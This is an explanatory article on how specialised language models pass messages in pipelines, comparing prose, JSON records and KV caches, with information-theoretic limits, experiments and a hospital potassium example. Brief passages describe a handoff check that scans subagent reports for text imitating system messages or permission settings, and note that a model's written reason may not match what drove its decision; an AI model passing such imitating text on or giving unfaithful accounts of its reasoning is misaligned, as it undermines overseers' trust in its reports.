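# Structured Messages and Free-Text Prompts Between Specialised Language Models

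## Specialised language models and the messages they exchange

A large language model is a program that continues a given text, called its prompt. It reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Many applications now use several models for one job. A *specialist model* is a language model that a designer has given one domain or role through training, instructions, tools or private data. When one model's output becomes another's input, the models form a *pipeline*, and each transfer of a message is a *handoff*. The pipeline's designer must choose the form of the messages, which can be ordinary prose, records with named fields, or numbers copied from the sending model's working memory.

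In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a short text file is enough to create a specialist. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* gives the example of a code reviewer, whose file contains a name, a line on when to use it, a list of permitted tools that only read and search files, a choice of underlying model, and a few sentences of instructions. Those instructions become the system prompt, the text that comes before any task. Two specialists can therefore run on the same model and differ only in their system prompts. Other specialists also differ in their training or tools. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, mentions a code-writing model that developers train further on program text, and a fact-checker with a tool for retrieving documents. His running example is a small medical pipeline. One component looks for anomalies in a patient's glucose readings, another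 retrieves guidelines and drafts a recommendation, a third scores the draft for safety, a fourth writes to the caregiver, and a supervisor picks which of them runs next.

### Why designers divide the work

Some reasons for dividing work among models apply to any team. Independent parts of a task can run at the same time, and, as Roitman notes, a second model can criticise or rederive what the first produced. Other reasons are specific to language models. A model can take in only a limited stretch of text, its context window, and a side task such as searching log files can fill that window with material nobody will need again. A subagent, Anthropic's word for a specialist that another model calls on, does the search in its own window and returns a summary. Dividing the work also limits the damage a model can do. Anthropic describes a documentation reviewer that has tools for reading and searching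 but none for writing, so it cannot alter the files by accident. A hospital might let one model query only the laboratory's records and another only the pharmacy's.

OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* advises developers to start with one agent (a model running with a role and tools) and to split the work only when the next part needs different instructions, tools or policy. Splitting early creates more prompts to maintain, more logs to read and more approval steps, without necessarily improving the result. Each split also creates a message, and the next model lacks any information the message omits unless it can find it another way.

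### What each model receives

In the simplest arrangement, a specialised model relies on its own instructions, the private sources its tools can open, and the messages it receives. Bai and Shi (2026) state in *MAS-PromptBench*, a test suite for teams of models, that a later agent therefore observes only what the earlier agents explicitly wrote.

Real software departs from this in both directions. A Claude Code subagent starts with a fresh window containing a task message from the main model and, usually, the project's standing instruction files and a snapshot of the state of the code. It does not include the earlier conversation or the files the main model has already read, although a subagent with reading tools can open those files. The exception is a *fork*, which inherits the whole conversation. In OpenAI's software kit, the receiving agent gets the entire previous conversation unless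 the developer supplies a filter, according to OpenAI's *Handoffs*. Inspect, the testing framework of the UK's AI Security Institute, behaves much the same way but strips out system prompts because, as UK AISI's *Multi Agent* explains, instructions for one agent easily confuse another.

Sending everything is not a safe default. In the trade-off that *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) describes, a receiver given the full context must work out again what is relevant, with a limited budget for doing so. A short message can present the relevant item directly, but it may omit something useful or put it in a form the receiver handles badly.

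### One potassium result in three forms

A laboratory-results model might have to tell a prescribing model that a patient's blood potassium is 6.1 mmol/L. NHS Scotland's primary-care guideline *Hyperkalaemia* classes 6.0 to 6.4 mmol/L as moderately high and advises repeating the test within one working day, recording an electrocardiogram, and stopping any medicine that may raise potassium. If the patient also has early acute kidney injury, the same reading counts as severe and calls for urgent referral. The reading may also be falsely high, and North Bristol NHS Trust lists damaged red cells, delayed transport and contamination from a sample-tube additive among the causes. The message therefore needs to state whose reading it is, when the blood was taken, and whether anyone has confirmed the result. The prescribing model also needs a current guideline among its private sources, because guidelines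 are revised. The UK Kidney Association's *Management of Hyperkalaemia in Adults* (2026) had versions in 2020 and 2023 before its latest in July 2026.

**As prose.** The laboratory model could write:

> Potassium for patient 4471 was 6.1 mmol/L on this morning's sample. It reached the lab late and nobody has repeated the test, so the figure may be too high. Please review the patient's medicines.

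The software pastes this into the prescribing model's prompt, below that model's own instructions. Feeding one model's free text into the next model's prompt is called *prompt chaining*. Free text can include anything the sender can put into words, such as a doubt that no structured form has a field for. But the receiving model has to infer some of the meaning. "This morning" refers to the wrong day if the message waits overnight, and nothing marks which parts are measurements, guesses or requests.

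**As a record.** JSON is a plain-text notation for names and values that most programming languages can read. The same handoff might look like this:

```json
{
  "sender": "lab-results-model",
  "receiver": "prescribing-model",
  "task": "medicines-review-4471",
  "message_type": "request",
  "content": {
    "patient": "4471",
    "test": "serum potassium",
    "value": 6.1,
    "unit": "mmol/L",
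    "time": "2026-12-03T08:40:00Z",
    "note": "Sample reached the laboratory late."
  },
  "provenance": {
    "source_id": "lab-report-88213",
    "producer": "hospital-laboratory",
    "confidence": 0.7,
    "checked": false
  }
}
```

This is a *structured message*, and the rule that fixes which fields it has and which values they may take is its *schema*.

The first four fields are the envelope, which is used for delivery. They identify the message's sender, its recipient, the job it belongs to and its kind. The kind matters because the same potassium value under "inform" would require no action. Roitman's schema has eight kinds, from "propose" to "failure", and is adapted from an older language for software agents.

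The value is a number, so a program can compare it with 6.0, and the unit makes its scale clear. Health services already exchange such records under a standard called FHIR, from the organisation HL7. HL7's *Observation serum potassium* is a complete example. It adds a code for the test, so that "K" and "potassium" are not mistaken for different tests, and a normal range of 3.5 to 5.5 mmol/L for interpreting its value of 5.4. The definition behind it, HL7's *Resource Observation*, also separates two times that the invented record combines: the time to which the result applies and the time the laboratory released it. A long gap between them is a warning that the sample may have been late.

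The last block holds *provenance labels*, fields that record where an item came from, who produced it and whether anyone checked it. The source identifier points to the original report. The producer differs from the sender because the laboratory measured the potassium, and the laboratory model is only a *relay* for that number, passing on content it did not originate. The confidence of 0.7 is the weakest field because it does not specify whether it rates the claim that the analyser read 6.1 or the claim that the patient's potassium really is 6.1, and a language model can write 0.7 as easily as any other token. The final field is too coarse because, with a plain true or false, a test that failed its check can look the same as one that nobody checked. *LDP* (2026), a proposed protocol for delegating work between models, therefore uses one field for whether a check took place and another for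 its status.

*VST* (2026), a message format for agents in financial research, marks whether an item has an observed or a speculative origin. In the hospital example, this would distinguish a measured potassium value of 6.1 from a forecast of 6.1. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to trace evidence through agent systems, refers to the general vocabulary that the web-standards body W3C published in 2013 for describing entities, activities, agents and relations of derivation. In those terms, the potassium value is an entity, the blood test is an activity, the laboratory is an agent, and the message derives from the report. The survey also calls for relations such as "update" and "invalidate", which would be needed to record a repeat test at 4.3.

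Using JSON doesn't guarantee any of this. A developer could delete the content block, paste the prose message into a single text field, and still have valid JSON. Roitman's schema works like that, with a natural-language content field and optional data beside it. *LDP* likewise criticises the JSON in A2A, a published protocol for agents, for putting a wrapper around the same wordy text. The provenance fields can also stay empty. HL7's specimen record is valid even though it names nobody as responsible for the result, because the standard makes that field optional.

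Some messages mix prose with a strict record. Bai and Shi define three grades of structure: free text; semi-structured messages, which put natural language under fixed headings; and structured messages, in which the values must also follow a constrained format. In *MASBench* (2026), a test of cooperation in which no agent has all the information, agents can send a line of fixed state data, a line of observations and one free-text sentence. The laboratory record is a similar mixture because it includes a note.

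The third form of message is a **KV cache**, which contains no words. A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, handles a prompt in two phases. During *prefill*, it processes all the tokens together and computes two lists of numbers for each token at every layer, a key and a value. During *decode*, it writes one token at a time, using the keys to set how much each earlier token's value contributes to the next token. It stores the keys and values in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them.

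To hand off the potassium result, the laboratory model processes the report and the software copies its cache to the prescribing model. The prescribing model can then continue "as if it had pre-filled the sender's context" (Liu, 2026, *Beyond tokens*). For a report of 40 tokens and a model with 32 layers, the message contains 2,560 lists of numbers. The tokens for the potassium value, 6.1, affect the lists at their own positions and at later ones, because each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, though no entry in the lists is itself 6.1. An *internal-state message* is a cache like this, or any other numerical state sent in place of text. It normally requires two models with matching or specially aligned internals.

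Passing hidden states between models instead of text is attractive because writing a token discards information. Before choosing a token, a model has a score for every token in its vocabulary, but the text keeps only the chosen one and loses the alternatives and their relative odds. Liu estimates that a single token carries at most 15 to 17 bits, while one hidden state, the list of numbers that a layer passes to the next, has a raw capacity above 40,000 bits. This comparison somewhat overstates the hidden state's advantage, because a message has many tokens, a hidden state's capacity is not a measure of the information it holds, and a message such as "6.1 mmol/L, not repeated" needs few bits in any form.

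### What a program can do with each form

The prose and the record are more alike than they look, because the prescribing model reads both as tokens. Roitman's schema includes a function that turns each record back into lines of text for the receiver's prompt. Much of the difference lies in what ordinary software can do with each before the model reads it.

| Step | Prose | JSON record | KV cache |
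|---|---|---|---|
| Parse (extract an item) | Only where the wording is predictable | By field name | Unpacks the arrays, finds no items |
| Validate | Length, forbidden strings | Types, units, ranges, missing fields | Array sizes, number format, model version |
| Filter | Cuts whole passages | Drops or keeps single fields | Cuts positions or layers, with no view of their content |
| Route | By what the software knows of the sender | By any field, including the value | By what the software knows of the sender |
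| Trace | The message as a whole | Each labelled item, back to its source | The transfer alone, unless someone keeps the text behind it |

A *handoff check* is a test that software applies to a message before the next model receives it. Claude Code runs one on prose. It scans each subagent's report for text that imitates the system's own messages or mentions permission settings, and adds a backslash or a warning line when it finds any. Anthropic states that the scan matches patterns and does not judge whether the content is malicious. The guards in *MASBench* go further and reject coordinates and quantities that the available evidence does not support. To do this, a program needs a definite claim and evidence to compare it with.

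A schema can catch only some errors. A permitted potassium range of 1 to 12 mmol/L would reject a value mistakenly changed to 61, but it would accept 6.7, which would wrongly move the patient into the severe band. Only a comparison with report 88213 would catch that error. Code can also do some of the clinical reasoning. A program can flag any value of 6.0 or more, and it can apply the referral rule if the record has a field for kidney injury. A model or a doctor must still judge what the late sample implies, which of the patient's medicines raised the potassium, and whether stopping that medicine would do more harm than the high potassium.

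### Five measures for comparing the forms

*Task accuracy* is the share of tasks on which the pipeline's final output is correct. What counts as correct depends on the task. Some tasks require an exact match with a reference answer, while others require a program that passes every hidden test. In the hospital, it might mean the right decision on each medicine.

*Fact recall* is the share of the original facts that can be recovered from a message. The content and provenance blocks above hold ten items. The sentence "Potassium is 6.1 mmol/L" preserves three of them (test, value and unit), so its recall is 30 per cent. Recall can be low when accuracy is high, or the reverse, because a message may drop seven facts that had no bearing on the decision or only the one that did.

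*Token count* covers what the sender writes and what each receiver reads. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) counts a message once for every recipient, so a broadcast to five models counts as five times its length. Field names and brackets also count, so a short record can take more tokens than the sentence it replaces. Token count is a poor measure for a KV cache handoff, which may use no message tokens but still moves a large block of data and takes up memory at the receiving end.

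*Selectivity* means sending each recipient only the information it needs. The prescribing model needs the potassium value, while a billing model needs only the fact that the laboratory ran the test. A program can send each model its own fields from a record, but if the message is prose, someone has to write two versions or trust a model to edit one. A cache is even harder to divide, because deleting the positions that held the patient's name does not remove the information from them that is already in later positions.

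*Human legibility* covers three properties. A message is **readable** if a person can understand it. People can read the prose above easily, the JSON with a little practice, and the cache only with special tools. A message is **checkable** if a person can test its claims against something outside it. Readable prose may offer no way to do this, but a source identifier does if it leads to a real report.

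The last property is whether a message is **faithful** to the computation that produced the sender's output. Language models do most of their computation in internal states, as *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) observes, and text describes it incompletely. This hardly matters when the laboratory model copies 6.1 from a report, since anyone can compare the two numbers, but it matters when a model draws a conclusion. If the prescribing model writes that it stopped a drug because of the potassium result, the sentence may be clear and the result may be real, but the decision may still have come from something else in its prompt. Putting the explanation in a field named "reason" doesn't make it more faithful.

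A KV cache is part of the sender's computation, so sending it involves no paraphrase, but nobody can read it. Better performance after the transfer does not show what the cache conveyed either. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) points out that a gain might come from the sender's content or simply from the extra computation the exchange adds.

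## Theory: what a message must carry

According to information theory, the message in a handoff cannot contain more information about the right answer than everything the sender had, whether the message is prose, a record or a KV cache. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) uses this limit to argue that a single model with the full context should usually do at least as well as a pipeline.

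### Why a message cannot add to its source

Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the sender's context, and M the message, which the sender computes from C, perhaps with some randomness. The mutual information I(Y; C) is the average amount by which knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. It is zero if C has no bearing on Y. What C and M reveal together splits in two ways, where the bar means "given":

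```
I(Y; C, M) = I(Y; C) + I(Y; M | C)
           = I(Y; M) + I(Y; C | M)
```

The term I(Y; M | C) is zero because M is computed from C, so a reader who already has C learns nothing more about Y from M. The term I(Y; C | M) cannot be negative, so I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), which is the data processing inequality. The difference between the two sides is I(Y; C | M), the relevant information missing from the message.

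Tran and Kiela then argue that the best reader of C has an error rate no higher than that of the best reader of M, because a reader of C can always generate M and apply whatever rule the reader of M would have used.

Suppose a laboratory report gives a potassium value of either 6.1 or 6.7, with equal probability, and the urgency of referral depends on which it is. If the laboratory model writes only "potassium is high", the message loses exactly one bit, and the receiver can only guess between the two values. If the model writes the number, the message loses nothing that matters to this decision, even if it omits the rest of the report. The inequality applies at every hop, so a later relay cannot recover a dropped fact from the message alone.

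### One model against several at equal budgets

Pipelines often beat single models in published comparisons, but they also tend to generate more text. Tran and Kiela therefore gave each arrangement the same cap on total *thinking tokens*, the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning. They used two sets of factual questions with short answers: FRAMES, and the MuSiQue questions that require four linked facts. (The "hops" in their title are steps between facts, not handoffs.) A separate model judged the answers.

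They compared a single call with five arrangements of several models. Sequential is the closest counterpart to a single call: a planner breaks the question into steps, workers take the steps in turn and pass messages forward, and an aggregator writes the answer. In Debate, two models answer separately and criticise each other before an aggregator decides. The averages below cover both question sets and four models: Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

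| Thinking-token budget | Single model | Sequential | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens, no arrangement has room for useful reasoning, so the first row is little help in comparing architectures. From 500 tokens up, the single model leads on average. It is clearly ahead of Sequential, but leads Debate by less than a percentage point at the two largest budgets.

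The average also hides differences between models. On MuSiQue at 10,000 tokens, the DeepSeek model scored 41.7% alone and 36.0% in Debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42.8% alone and 45.8% in Debate. The Gemini comparison is less certain because the token budget did not control how much reasoning the model did. A single Gemini call showed far less reasoning than the budget allowed, and several calls together showed more.

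All four models date from 2025. To see whether the pattern depended on one release, Tran and Kiela also ran a series of Gemini versions on MuSiQue without a cap. Both arrangements did better with stronger versions, and the single model stayed level with Sequential or slightly ahead of it.

Some of the pipeline's errors look like information lost in handoffs. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue at 1,000 tokens, the single model correctly answered 124 questions that Sequential got wrong. In 23 of them, the right answer appeared in Sequential's intermediate reasoning but not in its final answer. More often, the workers explored many entities and drifted from the question, a reasoning failure that the inequality does not cover.

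### Private sources, tools and crowded contexts

The argument assumes that C contains all the information any of the models has. This assumption is false when specialists have private sources, as in a hospital where only one model may query the pharmacy's records.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) states the condition exactly in *PACE*, a method for comparing single models and teams on equal resources. Let X_shared be the evidence every model receives and X₁ to X_K the evidence private to each. An exchange of messages can add information about Y if and only if I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | X_shared) is above zero. The condition applies to the private evidence taken together. Suppose three models each hold one random bit and Y is whether the number of ones is odd. Any two of the bits leave Y at even odds, but all three determine it, so a designer who tested the sources singly or in pairs would wrongly discard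 all of them.

Tools break the assumption in the same way, because a search result or a test run adds information that was not in C. An ideal reader with every record and every tool result would still do at least as well as any pipeline. But if privacy rules or context window limits make such a reader impossible to build, the theorem does not compare the pipeline with a practical alternative.

There is little evidence on how pipelines perform in these cases. Tran and Kiela leave tools out of scope. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-analysed nine published studies, and only 62 of the 474 comparisons with a sampled or budget-matched single model came from software engineering or web browsing. He concludes that they provide little evidence about long tasks in which models hold separate contexts or tools.

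A single model may also use its context badly. The inequality guarantees that C is at least as informative as M, but C̃, the part of C that the model effectively uses, may be less informative than M. If a single model handles a long or noisy context poorly, a pipeline that filters the context first could perform better.

Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging the text given to Qwen3-30B-A3B on MuSiQue, at a budget of 1,000 thinking tokens:

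- When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single model led. At 70%, Sequential was clearly better.
- Masking tokens produced a similar but weaker crossover.
- Deleting tokens brought the two close together, but at the heaviest level the single model again had a small edge.
- When they added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, the single model stayed ahead throughout.

Adding irrelevant sentences came closest to an ordinary crowded context, and it did not produce a reversal. Both arrangements started from the damaged text, so where Sequential won, it used the same information better. That is compatible with the inequality, which applies to readers who make no mistakes. For the same reason, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out, the theory does not rank a debate against a vote among independent samples when both use equal computation. Real models improve with extra computation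 on evidence they already have, and exchanging messages is one way to use it.

### When a correct probability is not enough

When specialists hold private evidence, the designer needs to know what each should send. Chu and Shen define *sufficiency* as whether a message format keeps enough information for the joint decision. They show that sending a conclusion with its probability can be insufficient, even when the probabilities are perfectly accurate.

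In one example, one model is told which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another is told which type the warehouse delivered. Each type is equally likely, and the order and delivery are independent. Whichever type it is told, each model correctly estimates a 50% chance that the order matches the delivery. Exchanging these estimates would not show whether they match, but exchanging the connector types would.

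Chu and Shen measure such a loss as follows. S is the information all the models share, U is all the private evidence, and `P*` is the list of exact probabilities that each model would report from S and its own part of U. They score predictions by logarithmic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the true outcome. The lowest expected loss is then the remaining uncertainty about Y, written H. The *reporting loss* is the extra loss from seeing the probabilities in place of the evidence:

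```
reporting loss = H(Y | S, P*) − H(Y | S, U)
               = I(Y; U | S, P*)
```

The second line follows because `P*` is computed from S and U, so it adds no information to them. This is the same gap as I(Y; C | M) above, with the private evidence as the source and the probabilities as the message. For the connectors, the first term is one bit and the second is zero, so the reports lose the entire answer.

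Probabilities do suffice in one important case, when the private observations are independent of each other once Y and S are known. Three separate sensors on one machine are an example. Each model's odds then equal the shared odds multiplied by the weight of its own evidence. Multiplying n models' odds together counts the shared evidence n times, so the combining program has to divide it out n − 1 times:

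```
joint odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ) / (shared odds)ⁿ⁻¹
```

Suppose three models each see the same inspection, which puts the odds that a machine is faulty at 3 to 1, and each also reads its own sensor, which is right 70% of the time. If all three sensors indicate a fault, each model correctly reports odds of 7 to 1, or 87.5%. Multiplying the three gives 343 to 1, or 99.7%, but this counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3² removes the two extra counts and gives the correct odds of about 38 to 1, or 97.4%. A program that ignored the overlap would overstate the odds ninefold, even though every number it received was correct. False confidence scores cause a different harm, which is harder to correct.

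Chu and Shen ran a test of each kind, mainly with compressed versions of two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B. On the sensor task, the corrected rule recovered the exact joint probability in all 32 combinations of readings. They then added capacity and temperature requirements to the connector task and tested 60 combinations of order and product. Combining the models' probability reports gave 44 correct answers, while forwarding the specifications to a final model gave 60. Both Qwen models had reported their probabilities exactly, so the 16 errors came from the probability format.

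The score of 44 overstates how well the probability reports did. Under the task's rules, only 18 of the 64 possible combinations are compatible, so a program that always answered "incompatible" would be right 72% of the time, almost as often as the pooled reports (73%).

A further test varied the reporting loss across nine settings. The predicted penalty for sending probabilities ranged from zero to 0.693 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the penalty measured for Qwen3.5-27B was always within 0.020 nats of the prediction. The formula predicts performance closely when the model reports and reads accurately.

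### Sending the question first

A sender can have too many facts to send them all, so Chu and Shen's second requirement, *selection*, is that it picks out the relevant ones. This is difficult if the sender lacks information about what the receiver needs. Their test case is a maintenance manual with K error codes, each marked "service" or "no service". One model has the manual and another has the current error code.

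If only the manual's holder may send, its message has to serve any possible query. Suppose two manuals differ at code 17. If both produced the same message, the reader would give the same answer for code 17 both times and be wrong once. Each manual therefore needs its own message. There are 2ᴷ possible manuals, so the message needs K bits. Allowing a small rate of errors lowers the number but leaves it proportional to K. If the reader sends its query first, naming one code out of K takes log₂ K bits, rounded up, and the reply takes one more. The total is then 7 bits instead of 64 for 64 codes, and 11 instead of 1,024 for 1,024 codes.

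Language models exchange tokens, so the saving depends on how the sender writes the table. Chu and Shen first used labelled entries such as "E017=1" and allowed 64 tokens for all delivered messages. On 100 manuals of 16 or 64 codes, both Qwen models answered all 100 queries correctly when the query was sent first. They answered 74 correctly when a simple program instead sent as many entries as would fit. Only seven entries fitted, and they included the requested one in 29 cases. In the other cases the reader had to guess, helped somewhat by knowing that exactly half of each manual's codes required service. When the manual's holder could see the query from the start, both methods scored 100.

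Results were slightly worse when a language model chose the entries without seeing the query, with 66 correct for the 9B model and 69 for the 27B. The models had no good basis for choosing, and they sent fewer entries than the limit allowed.

A denser notation removed the advantage of asking first. Written as hexadecimal digits in an agreed order, a full 64-code manual with its query took at most 33 tokens, compared with 460 for the labelled version. Both methods then answered all 50 sampled cases with Qwen3.5-27B. But the digits mean nothing without the agreed order, so a person could no longer check one entry at a glance.

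The third requirement, *utilisation*, is that the receiver correctly uses what arrives. For manuals of 1,024 codes, the prompt contained the complete hexadecimal table, which fitted within 256 tokens, but Qwen3.5-27B answered only 22 of 25 queries with a reasoning allowance of 4,096 tokens. When Chu and Shen raised the allowance to 32,768 tokens, it answered all 25. The difference is only three queries, but the prompts were identical, so a change in the message did not cause it.

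Asking first also scored 25 out of 25 here, with only 28 delivered tokens. However, its three model calls processed about 42,600 tokens per case, compared with about 5,100 for the full table at the shorter allowance. A designer who counted only the tokens in messages would choose asking first, even though it processes about eight times as many tokens overall.

### Reports that leave different amounts to look up

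So far the receiver has had to decide from the message alone, or after one fixed exchange. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, study a coordinating model that can go back to the source records before it commits to a plan. A good report can then either settle the decision at once or show the coordinator where to look in them.

The paper's example is a service centre with twelve appointments and regular staff for eleven. Each appointment has a record that may list a compatible outside provider, and identifying one such provider is enough to complete the plan. For each record, a specialist can send one yes-or-no answer about either whether a particular provider is available or whether any provider is. Both answers are accurate and one bit long. A yes about a particular provider completes the plan immediately, while a yes about any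 provider means the record must still be read once to find a name. However, if all twelve answers are no, the question about any provider establishes that no plan exists, while the question about a particular provider leaves open whether each record lists a different one.

Whether it is better to report about a particular provider or about any provider depends on how scarce providers are. Suppose each record independently lists no provider with probability 0.8, and otherwise lists one of six equally likely providers. By the formulas of Ao and colleagues, reports about a particular provider leave an average of 3.5 records to read, and reports about any provider leave 0.9. If the probability of an empty record falls to 0.4, the averages become 0.5 and 1.0, so reports about a particular provider are better. A schema designer choosing between a field for a named provider and a field for "any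 available" could not tell which is better from length or accuracy.

Ao and colleagues prove that for a broad class of allocation problems with independent sources, the designer needs to consider only two kinds of report at each source: one that identifies the most likely resources, and one that separates "none" from "some". They also prove that when reports are chosen to maximise immediate completion, the later reading can exceed the achievable minimum by any factor as the number of sources grows.

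Two specialists' reports also have to fit together. Suppose two providers must find a shared time slot among 100, numbered 00 to 99, and each has exactly one slot free. Each provider's specialist may send one digit of that slot's number. With *identical* reports, both specialists send the first digit. If both send 7, ten slots remain possible for each provider, and the coordinator may need up to ten yes-or-no checks of the records. With *crossed* reports, one specialist sends the first digit and the other sends the second. If they send 7 and 4, the providers can only share slot 74, and two checks always suffice. In both designs, each report has ten possible values and leaves ten possible slots for the provider it describes.

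That advantage applies to the worst case. If the two slots are random and unrelated, reports in identical formats disagree nine times out of ten, which immediately shows that there is no shared slot. A simple search then averages 0.64 checks, while crossed reports average 1.1. Crossed reports do better on average when the providers' slots tend to coincide. The best format therefore depends on the statistics of the sources and on whether the designer cares more about the average delay or the longest one.

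In the same analysis, Ao and colleagues divide the risk of a wrong plan into the lowest risk achievable from the available information and an excess caused by using that information badly. A reviewing model that rereads the reports can reduce only the excess, while one that opens another record can also lower the achievable risk. In a small test with a language-model coding assistant, reviewers who had only the reports reached a correct decision in five of eight cases, and reviewers who could open the source records did so in all eight. The test illustrates the distinction, but eight cases are too few to measure its size.

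An earlier version of the paper included a more striking result. On 200 multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 mini scored 90.7% alone and 22.5% after five stages of prose relay, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The October 2026 version omits this experiment. The result was also weak evidence about ordinary pipelines, because the first model was told to analyse the question without answering it and the later models never saw the question. The first message could have left out the answer choices, and by the data-processing argument no later model could then have recovered them.

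### Ideal readers and actual models

A limit on a message format applies to every model that uses it, so a better model would not have scored higher from Chu and Shen's probability reports. Gemma-4-E4B, a small model from a different family, scored 44 out of 60 from those reports, the same as the two Qwen models, and 60 out of 60 from the forwarded specifications.

The formulas do not predict how close a model comes to the limit. In three of the nine settings that varied the reporting loss, Chu and Shen held the difficulty of the full problem constant while the predicted penalty for sending probabilities fell from 0.393 to 0.074 nats. For Qwen3.5-9B, the smaller model, the measured penalty rose from 0.150 to 0.375 nats, even excluding its invalid answers. It increasingly misreported its probabilities as the sensors became more reliable, and it also made mistakes when it had all the evidence.

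Asking first is efficient in theory, but it failed with Gemma. In 32 of 50 exchanges, the query never reached the manual's holder, usually because Gemma sent a valid but empty message. Gemma answered 35 of 50 queries correctly, compared with 37 when a program sent whatever entries fitted. All 16 answers were correct when both the query and the requested entry arrived. Qwen3.5-9B also occasionally left out the query, and the reader then usually gave a wrong answer with complete certainty.

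Language models can likewise fail to pool private evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of Llama 3.1 8B a choice among four candidates. The criteria they all saw favoured the wrong candidate, while the criteria divided among them favoured the right one. One copy with all the evidence chose correctly in 92.5% of 200 cases. Five copies that debated with divided evidence chose correctly in 18.2%, which is below chance, and used about thirty times as many tokens. In only 6% of cases did every copy mention all of its private criteria. The model could evidently use the facts when it had them, so much of the failure came from copies not sharing them. A schema with a required field for each private criterion would address that fault, though this experiment did not test one.

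These diagnoses were possible because the experimenters had generated the tasks and knew the probability of every outcome. Nobody knows these probabilities for a clinical note or a bug report, so nobody can calculate how much relevant information a summary of one has lost. Researchers can still use Chu and Shen's comparison, in which they give the same model all the evidence, see whether it succeeds, and then check which facts the message delivered.

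## Experiments on a single exchange

Most experiments on messages between models measure information indirectly, by changing the message and comparing the final answers while keeping the models and the task as steady as possible. Some change the message's form, such as from prose to JSON, and others change its content, such as from a full chain of reasoning to a bare conclusion. Form and content are hard to separate in practice, because a schema with a confidence field makes the model give a confidence value that it might have left out of a prose message.

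### How software makes a model follow a schema

A developer who wants JSON from a language model can ask for it in the prompt. The model usually returns valid JSON, but it can still omit a bracket or add a sentence before the record. Software then has to check the output and, if it is invalid, prompt the model again. JSON Schema's *dottxt case study* describes such retries as expensive and slow, with no guarantee that any attempt will succeed.

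The alternative is **constrained decoding**, which intervenes while the model is writing:

1. Before the model starts, software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determines how any partly written record may continue.
2. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, as it always does.
3. The software masks each token that the grammar disallows at that point, setting its probability to zero, and rescales the others so that they add up to one.
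4. The software picks one of the remaining tokens, moves to the matching place in the grammar, and repeats until the record is complete.

JSON Schema dates use hyphens, so once a model has written "2026" in a date field, a correct constrained-decoding engine allows a hyphen next and masks a slash. The company .txt, which develops constrained-decoding software, uses this case to show how two engines can disagree about the same schema. The guarantee that output will match the schema therefore depends on how correctly the engine interprets it.

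The guarantee also covers only the message's form. Suppose the laboratory model reaches the "checked" field after reading a report that does not mention a repeat test. It might give 70% to "unknown", 18% to "false", 6% to "true" and 6% to everything else. If the schema permits only true or false, masking leaves 24% of the original probability, and rescaling turns it into 75% for "false" and 25% for "true". One record in four would then mark the result as checked. The prescribing model would receive a valid field with no sign that the laboratory model had given most of the probability to "unknown". Adding "unknown" to the permitted values would fix this case.

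Masking also works one token at a time. It allows any token that can still lead to a valid record, even if the model assigns a low probability to every valid ending from there. Masking can therefore make the model produce a record that has a low probability as a whole under the unmasked model.

### The dispute over format and reasoning

In 2024, researchers disagreed about whether these methods make models reason worse. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared free prose with three ways of getting a structured answer: using a provider's "JSON mode", which they took to be a form of constrained decoding; asking for the structure in the prompt; and having the model answer in prose, then convert that answer. The tests involve one model answering alone, but they are relevant to the sender's side of any handoff.

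Their clearest figures come from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from prompts that only asked for JSON. Some prompts left the fields open, and others required a reasoning field and an answer field. The last column gives the share of each model's JSON answers that failed to parse.

| Model | Prose | JSON, open fields | JSON, prescribed fields | Failed to parse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
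| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.03% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% | 60.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% | 22.8% |

Tam and colleagues conclude that parsing errors are not the main cause of the losses. That fits GPT-3.5 Turbo, which lost 27 points while producing almost no unreadable answers. It fits Claude 3 Haiku and Llama less well. They lost 63 and 26 points respectively, both close to their rates of parsing failure, so much of their loss may come from malformed JSON rather than worse reasoning. Gemini, the fourth model, lost no points.

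One cause of worse reasoning was the order of the fields. In another task, which required joining the last letters of several names, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the answer field before the reasoning field in every response. Models generate text in sequence, so the reasoning steps came too late to affect the answer. When a model answered in prose first and then converted its response to the required format, accuracy was almost the same as for prose alone.

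Structure often did no harm on classification tasks and sometimes helped. Gemini 1.5 Flash improved markedly in JSON mode on a test with 49 possible diagnoses. Tam and colleagues suggest that limiting the possible answers prevents some selection errors.

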